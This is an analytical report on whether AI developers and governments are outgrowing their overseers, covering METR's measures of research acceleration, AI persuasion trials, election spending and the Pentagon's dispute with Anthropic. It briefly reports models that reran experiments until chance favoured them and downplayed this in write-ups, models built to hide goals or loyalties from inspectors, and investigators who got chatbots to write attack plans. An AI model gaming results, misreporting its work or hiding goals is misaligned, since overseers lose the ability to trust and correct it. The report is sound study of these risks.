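The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the results, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on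 well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate is based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. At 1.9 times the old pace, an overseer six months behind is missing what used to be more than eleven months of progress, compared with less than seven months at 1.1 times.

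Other measures of the speed-up are cruder. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to work out what the figure implies for the speed of research. If coding used to take half of the engineers' time, and each piece of code still required the same amount of other work, even instantaneous coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the engineers have found ways to avoid some of that other work or that much of the extra code is worth little.

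METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small randomised trial in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Fable 5 is publicly available, so a regulator with programmers could get much the same benefit.

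AI is still poor at doing research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a new training technique. Epoch compared the results with a recently published human technique that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated near-identical training runs until chance made their methods look better, and played this down in their write-ups. Two newer models still didn't fully match the human technique, even though it was probably in their training data. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who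 had worked on those questions rejected both results.

These findings are compatible with METR's. A model can double a laboratory's pace when people choose the problems and check the answers, yet fail when it has to do both itself. How long this limitation will last is uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research in July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027. Todd extends one company's internal trend through the kind of work that the models in Epoch's test failed to do.

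AI's uneven abilities may favour principals. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and they say the models are becoming harder to measure. Progress remains exponential on tasks whose results a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when models designed new tests of AI for METR, its staff judged none of the tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing tests and judging arguments are a large part of an overseer's job, whereas developers write a lot of code. If this pattern holds, the same model speeds up a developer's work more than an overseer's, even if both get it on the same day.

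### Models that outsiders cannot use

Companies also have unreleased models, so a legislature that judges a company by its products will be somewhat out of date. Mowshowitz reports that including Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, a sceptic could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump.

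An unreleased model can give a company a political advantage as well as a head start on its next product. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that a few executives or officials could reserve the strongest systems for themselves, citing security or productivity. They could then use these systems for political strategy and propaganda, or to look for weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. Their opponents would be using older models, perhaps without knowing it.

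It is hard for outsiders to tell how far ahead the internal models are. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The numbers are close, but the public version was more confident than the private one. METR could make the comparison only because Anthropic gave it access.

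A regulator could have a licence to use the same model as an AI company and still run far fewer copies of it. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies devote something like 10,000 times as much computing power to their own use of AI as ordinary users have. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar estimate that by 2030 a leading company could run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-level AI, if such AI existed and ran as efficiently as the human brain.

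### Money and elections

Revenue gives a company power over an overseer mostly by paying for things like lawyers, lobbyists and computing power, and by making any fixed fine easier to pay. Investors' money can do the same before the revenue arrives. Newsroom America mentions that Anthropic recently had a blockbuster stock-market flotation. But a flotation also gives overseers new ways to check a company, because a listed company owes its shareholders audited accounts and can face penalties for misleading them. A government can also tax the company's profits, so some of the money strengthens the overseer.

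The 2026 midterms directly tested political spending. The AI networks copied their method from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the crypto industry. Sledge describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour unwelcome regulation and rewarding friendly ones from both parties. It works largely by deterrence, since a legislator who fears an expensive campaign may drop a bill before anyone spends a dollar.

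In November the threat weakened considerably. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the two industries together spent $250 million and that their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the next morning. Most of the losing money came from crypto, but White also lists about $7.6 million that AI groups spent supporting seven candidates who lost, including nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. One of the few competitive races in which an AI group got the result it wanted was in Colorado, where the Anthropic-backed network Public First spent $600,000 against an incumbent who lost. Public First wants stronger safeguards, so that result is hardly a victory over regulators.

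The industry also spent heavily on opposing sides. Stan reports that in the New York primary Alex Bores lost, Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, while Leading the Future, the network that wants light regulation, spent more than $8.1 million against him. Leading the Future started with around $100 million and finished the cycle with just over $20 million. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

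The money may still have had some effect. Many of the losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats took Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped decide key races. Without the spending, these candidates might have lost by more. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) also notes that industry super PACs give small sums to candidates who are certain to win, which inflates the PACs' success rates and rewards loyalty. Some of the money may therefore buy access to sitting members without changing who gets elected. Still, if money reliably gave AI companies power over Congress, the 2026 results should have shown it.

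### Persuasion

Campaign spending might persuade more people if AI did the campaigning. An electorate checks a government, and indirectly a company, only if it wants to, so a principal that could change enough minds would not need to defeat anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that compared AI with skilled human persuaders.

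In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders were paid well, and the best stood to win up to £1,000:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused (points) | AI's advantage over them (points) |
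|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters lost to the AI even though they had practised against it and seen what it would have written in their place. The AI's advantage disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at human speed and length, which cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

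In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 percent of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6 percent.

When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A lasting shift of 1.9 points could still decide a close election, but the participants were volunteers in an online study, whereas a campaign would have to get ordinary voters to have a long text conversation with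 a machine, probably more than once.

Whether persuasive AI helps principals more than overseers depends on who controls it. The experiments used commercial models that a charity or a legislator's campaign could also use, and Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap persuasion might help small groups compete with rich ones. But they think it could also favour the powerful, because the companies, campaigns and governments with the most resources could deploy the best systems most widely. They add that the companies that build the models could decide which positions their models can be used to argue for, which would give them an advantage even if every user had equal access. A company facing a bill it disliked would have an obvious reason to use that advantage.

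### Parity and diffusion

No company has a clear lead over the others. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best models. Overseers can buy the leading public models on the day of release.

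METR's estimated acceleration drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so the drop may not mean that the leading developer is widening its lead.

Parity between companies gives a government some protection. If one company refuses its terms, the government can turn to another, and each company has reason to report a rival that cheats. The protection is weaker when the leading companies want the same thing, as they would if a bill threatened all of them equally. So far they have disagreed about regulation enough to spend millions of dollars opposing each other.

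As AI spreads, overseers gain the same capabilities as principals, only later, and this delay does limited damage while progress is steady. For most public bodies, though, the delay is longer than the few months that separate open-weight models from the best ones. An agency has to buy the system, train its staff and change its procedures. Some researchers argue that organisational change sets the pace of AI's effects, and if they are right, reorganising will account for most of the delay. Companies have to reorganise too, but an AI developer has its own models first and needs to use them well to survive.

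### Three pairs of principals and overseers

A company probably does gain AI capability faster than the state that regulates it. It has the internal models and most of the computing power, and AI seems to help more with building models than with evaluating them. There is much less evidence that the company is gaining leverage over the state. Higher benchmark scores don't weaken a state's police or courts, and the state starts with an enormous lead. Even if the state gained nothing from AI, a company whose strength doubled every six months would take five years to close a lead of 1,000 to 1. No company has shown growth like that in its power over a government, as opposed to its models' test scores. Election spending, the one channel with publicly measurable results, went badly for companies.

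The argument is stronger for a head of government facing courts and a legislature, though there is less evidence for it. Courts gain little leverage from better AI because they depend on officials whom the head of government can replace. A legislature gains more because it can use AI to search budgets and agency records, and can refuse to fund a system it distrusts. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. They also expect pressure to make government AI follow the law rather than the head of government. The danger they describe requires AI well beyond what existed when they wrote in April 2025. The measurements of research speed and persuasion don't show whether presidents are gaining power relative to judges. A record of which government jobs AI has taken over, and whose orders it follows in them, would be better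 evidence.

Comparing growth rates works best between a leading state and its rivals, because each side has laboratories, chips and an army, and AI could improve all of them. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so a lag of some months is also roughly the gap between the two leading countries, at least in models that anyone can inspect. A lag that short would matter little if progress stayed steady. But if AI took over most AI research, the leader's advantage could compound, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that very rapid development might let one country dominate all the others. That would require the leader's AI to speed up research more than the follower's AI does, and the follower to be unable to close the gap by copying or theft. METR's findings make the first condition more plausible than it was a year ago, but they come from one company and don't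 address the second. Even if both conditions held, a follower with nuclear weapons might keep much of its leverage.

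## How overseers lose the ability to enforce

A company or government with much better AI than its overseers still has to obey them as long as they can enforce their rules. Step 2 of the closing-window argument claims that overseers will lose this ability once the capability gap is wide enough. To enforce a rule, overseers have to detect a breach, decide on a response, impose it, and withstand whatever the company or government does in return. A capability gap could make overseers fail at any of these tasks, though probably not all at once.

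### From breach to penalty

If each of the four works 90 percent of the time and failures are independent, the overseer penalises 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, of breaches. A principal that cares only about money will obey if the penalty is more than about 1.5 times what it gains from a breach. If detection drops to 20 percent, the overseer penalises about 15 percent of breaches, and the penalty has to be nearly seven times the gain. Legislators can therefore make up for weak inspectors with larger fines, until the fines exceed what the principal can pay or what a judge will order.

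Detection probably weakens first. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect careful testing before any army deploys AI, but they doubt it would reliably expose a system secretly loyal to one person. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Hidden loyalties would be hardest to find if the company that built the systems had much better technology than the inspectors, in which case the capability gap itself would make detection fail.

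Deciding on a response takes time and expertise. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar estimate that an advanced AI system could do a month's thinking in a day, or even a year's. At the slower speed, a principal using such a system could do seven and a half years' worth of thinking about how to respond during a three-month investigation. Overseers with similar AI could analyse the evidence just as fast, but they would still have to hold hearings, give the accused a chance to reply and win a vote.

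To impose a penalty, an overseer needs something the principal would mind losing, someone able to take it away, and the ability to withstand the consequences. A regulator that suspended a company's models might disable banks and hospitals that run on them, and voters might blame the regulator. Officials can also lose their jobs. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, points out that the Supreme Court has let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. An agency head who fines a company the president favours may be fired before collecting the fine.

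### Dependence and the power to impose costs

Mohseni gives a condition for when leverage is enough. A stronger and a weaker side divide one unit of resources. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the stronger side could produce without the weaker side's cooperation. Let γ be the cost that the weaker side could impose in a conflict, as a fraction of what the stronger side could produce with all the resources. If the two fail to agree, the stronger side is left with θ − γ. If they agree and the weaker side gets a share x, the stronger side has 1 − x. A stronger side that cares nothing for the weaker one accepts the deal only if

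1 − x > θ − γ, or equivalently x < 1 − θ + γ.

The weaker side can therefore keep its earlier standard of living, without relying on goodwill, only if the share it needs is below 1 − θ + γ, where Mohseni assumes that γ is no larger than θ. Leverage is sufficient only if the share that sustains the weaker side's labour and institutions is also below that limit.

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need a share of 0.2 to live as they did before, and that this also sustains their work and institutions:

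| Stronger side's independence (θ) | Cost the weaker side can impose (γ) | Limit on the weaker side's share | Is leverage enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.60 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.15 | no |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.25 | yes |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | yes |

Between the first row and the second, the limit falls by 0.45, and growing independence accounts for 0.40 of that. The rest comes from the fall in γ, which happens if the stronger side's output doubles while the damage the weaker side can do stays the same. In the last row, the weaker side has nothing to offer and survives because it can do harm. Mohseni doesn't count this as a mutually beneficial relationship, because the stronger side would be better off if the weaker side didn't exist.

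The share people need can also fall. If AI made resources ten times as productive instead of five, people would need a share of only 0.1, and the leverage in the second row would be enough, provided that so small a share still sustained their work and institutions. So there is no fixed capability gap at which leverage stops being enough. Mohseni doubts that the needed share can keep falling forever, because people need land, food and energy, and technology reduces those needs only up to a point.

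The condition shows only that an acceptable deal exists. If the stronger side has all the bargaining power, it will give the weaker side just enough to keep it working, or what it would get without a deal if that is more. In the first row of the table, a stronger side that could keep people working for a share of 0.1 might give them only that, although it would have conceded nearly 0.6 to avoid a breakdown. If several stronger parties compete for the weaker side's cooperation, they can raise its share to at most 1 − θ, which is 0.5 in the first row and 0.1 in the second.

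When the AI is obedient, the people who control it, its principals, are the stronger side. A principal's independence is then how much of its output would continue if its workers, suppliers and other outsiders stopped cooperating. Others can impose losses on the principal through means such as fines, cancelled contracts and arrests. In this case, courts and regulators can protect people by making conflict damaging to the principal, but only while those losses remain large compared with what the principal can produce.

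The same comparison works for a single rule. If obeying a rule would reduce the principal's output by a fraction r, and refusing would lead to a complete breakdown, the principal does better to obey as long as r is below 1 − θ + γ. With the numbers in the second row, overseers could still enforce a rule that reduced the principal's output by 10 percent, but not one that reduced it by 20 percent. On this account, overseers lose the ability to enforce different rules at different times, rather than all at the single threshold that step 2 describes. Rules that reduce output the most, such as a ban on training larger models, would be among the first they could no longer enforce, while they may be able to enforce rules that reduce it very little, such as a duty to publish safety reports, for a long time. This fits the weak version of the closing-window argument better than the strong one.

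### Inputs that a principal cannot buy elsewhere

Suppliers have no leverage if a principal can replace them with identical ones, as with the lone AI researcher. Mohseni's reasoning is the same as for any price war. If one group asks for more, another offers the same thing for slightly less, until nobody gains from supplying it. Suppliers have leverage only if they act together or if one of them has something the others can't provide.

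A state that offers an AI company only land and electricity for a data centre can't demand much in return if a neighbouring state offers the same. A government that can close a large market to the company has more leverage, because a large market is harder to replace than a data centre site.

Advanced chips and data centres are the obvious inputs for overseers to control, and many proposals for governing AI rely on controlling them. Mohseni agrees that such control preserves leverage but points out that the leverage belongs to whoever has the control. In one of the paper's calculations, a small elite that controls what the AI depends on stays at least as well off as before, without anyone's goodwill, until the AI is almost fully independent. The rest of the population needs a great deal of goodwill much earlier. A government that controlled all advanced computing would gain leverage over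 AI companies, but citizens would then need some leverage over the government.

### When orders no longer need people

Powerful people have always had to persuade others to carry out their orders, so needing a large staff is a check on their power. Suppose an illegal order needs 100 people, each with a 2 percent chance of refusing or leaking in a way that stops it. The chance that nobody stops it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If AI takes over the work of 90 of them, that chance rises to about 82 percent. Real people influence one another, so one refusal may encourage more, and fear may silence everyone. But the example shows how most of the protection could disappear well before automation is complete.

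Armies matter most to enforcement. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when those troops could keep the rest of the army from intervening. A leader might therefore need to automate only part of the armed forces. In one of their scenarios, a country threatened by a rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. An ordinary argument about command and military readiness is enough to create this danger, even if the leader hasn't planned a coup.

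In a similar scenario inside a company, an AI project replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want the system to have ethical limits too, but managers persuade the company that these would reduce productivity. The system will then carry out harmful but legal instructions that a human engineer might have objected to, possibly including one to give the next models a hidden loyalty.

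Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. A leader would again need several people's agreement. They think that without such measures, a new ruler could use AI workers to defeat strikes and civil disobedience, and could even replace the supporters who helped with the coup.

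Workers and taxpayers are a slower kind of check. Mohseni summarises an argument by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues that states and economies have served people's interests partly because they relied on human labour and thinking, and that automation removes this reason. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Drago and Laine, takes a similar view. Mohseni also cites a precedent from political science: states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. A government that raised most of its revenue from a few AI companies might have to listen to those companies more than to its voters.

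Physical work gives people some extra time. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar quote a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which mass production might reduce to less than $1. Robots still can't do most manual jobs, so for now their skill matters more than their price. Voters can also remove a government in elections, whether or not it needs anyone's labour. Retired people pay little tax on wages, yet politicians court them. The taxpayer argument is therefore most worrying where elections are already weak.

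MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI researchers' influence to fade once AI automates their work. For now, researchers can at least protest across company lines. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' rival, in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. But a court brief harms an employer much less than a strike would.

### What regulators can do in late 2026

The federal government's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is a small overseer. Kornbluh, a critic of the administration's approach to AI, puts its budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. The maximum daily fine under the proposed FRONTIER Act would equal the centre's annual budget. The centre's new testing programme is secret, and it is also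 voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses a request to withdraw one. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, signed in 2025, caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, or 3 percent of revenue, while the maximum California penalty for a single violation is 0.002 percent. The European maximum also grows with the company's revenue, which in Mohseni's terms keeps γ from shrinking.

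Regulators can learn a lot about products that are already on sale. According to Kornbluh, the Government Accountability Office (which investigates for Congress) reported in November 2026 that its staff had posed as attackers and got four leading chatbots to write workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid. Each took less than 12 hours. The investigators needed no special access and little money.

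When a company keeps a model to itself, outsiders can examine only what the company lets them see. METR could compare Anthropic's public and private reports only because Anthropic supplied both, and a company with something to hide could have shared less. Forcing companies to disclose what they know would help, but overseers would still miss whatever the companies themselves haven't found out. Kornbluh quotes Anthropic's warning, in its own stock-market filing, that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify".

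Several proposals would strengthen parts of enforcement. A bill from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy would improve detection by making companies report safety incidents and having government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use. A plan that experts drew up for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, would also improve detection by having state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest laboratories. It would help the state impose its decisions too, because laboratories would have to prove that they could shut a model down, and the state could order them to do it.

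Kornbluh would speed up decisions with default rules that take effect when an agency misses its deadline, as Congress once arranged for hazardous waste. An agency with its own source of funding would be harder to punish through its budget. If citizens and state attorneys general could also sue, a president couldn't end enforcement by firing one regulator. These measures would mostly make enforcement depend less on one agency's skill and courage. None would require overseers to match a company's AI, which suggests that law can offset at least part of a capability gap.

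### The Pentagon's attempt to coerce Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used much of its power against Anthropic, a leading AI company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover.

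On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders and gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he said, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency. Or it might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. As the California court later observed, the two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

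Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that, if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026.

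A state can evidently still hurt a leading AI company within days. The government had no difficulty deciding on a response or imposing it, and it had not yet used the Defense Production Act. This case is evidence against the view that AI companies have already outgrown governments. But the department didn't get what it asked for, since Anthropic kept its two restrictions. In the model's terms, the company valued those restrictions enough to accept serious harm, so a government's power to hurt a company doesn't guarantee that the company will obey.

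The government also seems to have needed Anthropic more than it admitted. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and the order to stop using it gave the military up to six months to switch. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, the department's chief negotiator emailed Anthropic that the two sides were very close to a deal. By April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, the company's newest model. A company with a clearly better model than its rivals is harder to replace, which gives it some leverage.

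The episode is weaker evidence about a government's ability to *regulate*. Officials were using contracts to punish a supplier for limiting what the government could do. If Anthropic's other revenue grows, the same loss of government business will hurt it less. By late November, according to Kornbluh, Anthropic was going public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The government had already argued in court that the company's rising value showed it wasn't being harmed. The California court replied that its own injunction had prevented much of the damage.

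### A supplier and the courts as checks on the state

When the Pentagon uses Claude, the state is the principal, and its overseers include the courts and its supplier, Anthropic. Anthropic's limits on military use existed only in the contract, and the company was in a poor position to detect a breach. It couldn't see the military's prompts or how the department used Claude. A monitoring system in the government version recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. The company also couldn't alter or shut down a deployed model.

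Even asking how the military used its model proved risky for Anthropic. One of its executives apparently asked a military software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation. The department later cited the question as a reason to distrust the company, though Anthropic's chief executive had assured officials that it did not object to that use.

Anthropic's main sanction was refusing to supply Claude, but the department could use other suppliers. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. This is close to Mohseni's case of identical suppliers, although Claude had particular strengths. Anthropic's refusal would have restrained the government more if the other leading companies had insisted on the same two limits.

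Officials did little to check the president either. Agencies began carrying out his order on the day he posted it, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible. The California court later found that eight agencies other than the Pentagon had acted without legal authority. Officials might well refuse a much worse order, such as one to fire on a crowd. But human staff can stop an unlawful order only if they recognise that it is unlawful and are prepared to say so, which is a lot to expect in a few hours.

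The courts did better at first. Anthropic sued on March 9, and the California court issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, 27 days after the president's order. In August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The official justification was a four-page memo written one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. The department abandoned its original claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. The court let the department choose another supplier but barred it from punishing Anthropic across the government and its contractors.

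The government obeyed the preliminary injunction for more than five months and never asked for an emergency stay. This matters for a theory about courts losing the ability to constrain the executive, because it means that as of 2026 a single district judge could stop a presidential order against a company.

An appeals court in Washington was more deferential when it considered a parallel designation under a different law, which covers sabotage by "any person," not just an adversary. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the dangers of having judges manage military AI purchases during a war. On September 25 they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

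The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relies on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work as intended. The majority rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the department had acted on Anthropic's refusal to accept an essential contract term, not on the company's support for AI regulation.

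The judges' difficulty understanding AI may have affected the result. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May one judge in the eventual majority worried that the model was still unpredictable, and the other called it "a fundamental black box". They took this as a reason to trust the department's judgement. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing. But the California court concluded that opacity couldn't justify singling out Anthropic, because the department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. If judges defer to the executive on technology they can't assess, better AI could weaken courts without anyone disobeying them.

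On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of late November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case.

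The ruling creates a problem for a safeguard that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend. They want AI companies to enforce their terms of service technically, because a powerful leader can't simply cancel a limit that is built into the system. A limit that exists only in a contract is much weaker, as Anthropic found when it couldn't see what the military was doing with Claude. But the majority treated built-in limits as evidence that a product was a security risk. If that reasoning stands, a company that builds in limits strong enough to restrain the government gives it a legal reason to buy from someone else.

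## Which losses of control cannot be reversed

Step 3 of the closing-window argument says that some losses of control are permanent, meaning that overseers who can no longer enforce rules on a principal can't regain that ability by any means available to them. Anthropic's defeat at the appeals court in Washington, by contrast, is reversible. The full court may overturn the ruling, Congress can rewrite the procurement law, and voters can elect a president who buys AI on other terms. *Irreversibility* can come about in three ways, which writers on AI often fail to distinguish.

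### Impossible, unaffordable or forbidden

Some changes are physically impossible to undo. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and suitable chips can run the model. If a company publishes the weights and thousands of people download them, no government can find and delete every copy.

Other changes can be undone, but only through disruption that governments are usually unwilling to accept. A country whose hospitals, banks and army all run on one company's AI could switch it off and rebuild its old systems. A government that won't accept a year of disruption to enforce a reporting rule might accept it after an AI-assisted attack that killed thousands.

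A change can also last because the person who gained from it won't allow anyone to undo it. A president with an army of obedient robots could restore free elections, but nobody else could. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) treats such cases as central to what people mean by "lock-in", and points out that definitions based on what is possible leave them out, because the people in power could change things but won't. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines the term by probability instead. A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards.

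The closing-window argument mostly concerns principals who have power and refuse to give it up. Barnett's analysis, the most detailed account of how governments could lose control, is instead mostly about changes that are impossible or very hard to undo.

### Barnett's fifteen pathways

Barnett asks whether governments could still, if they later wanted to, impose a regime on AI development modelled on the one Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. States would ban training runs above a threshold of computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). They would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would make the threshold useless. Each state would let its rivals verify its compliance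 with these measures.

Scher and colleagues suggest banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring those above 10²². Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The ban would be strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit.

The regime concentrates on training because training is easier to see. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the option of imposing the regime, and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

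| Rating | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, and gains from running models for longer; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of AI that can survive and spread on its own |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; training spread over many small sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes |
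| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of international verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

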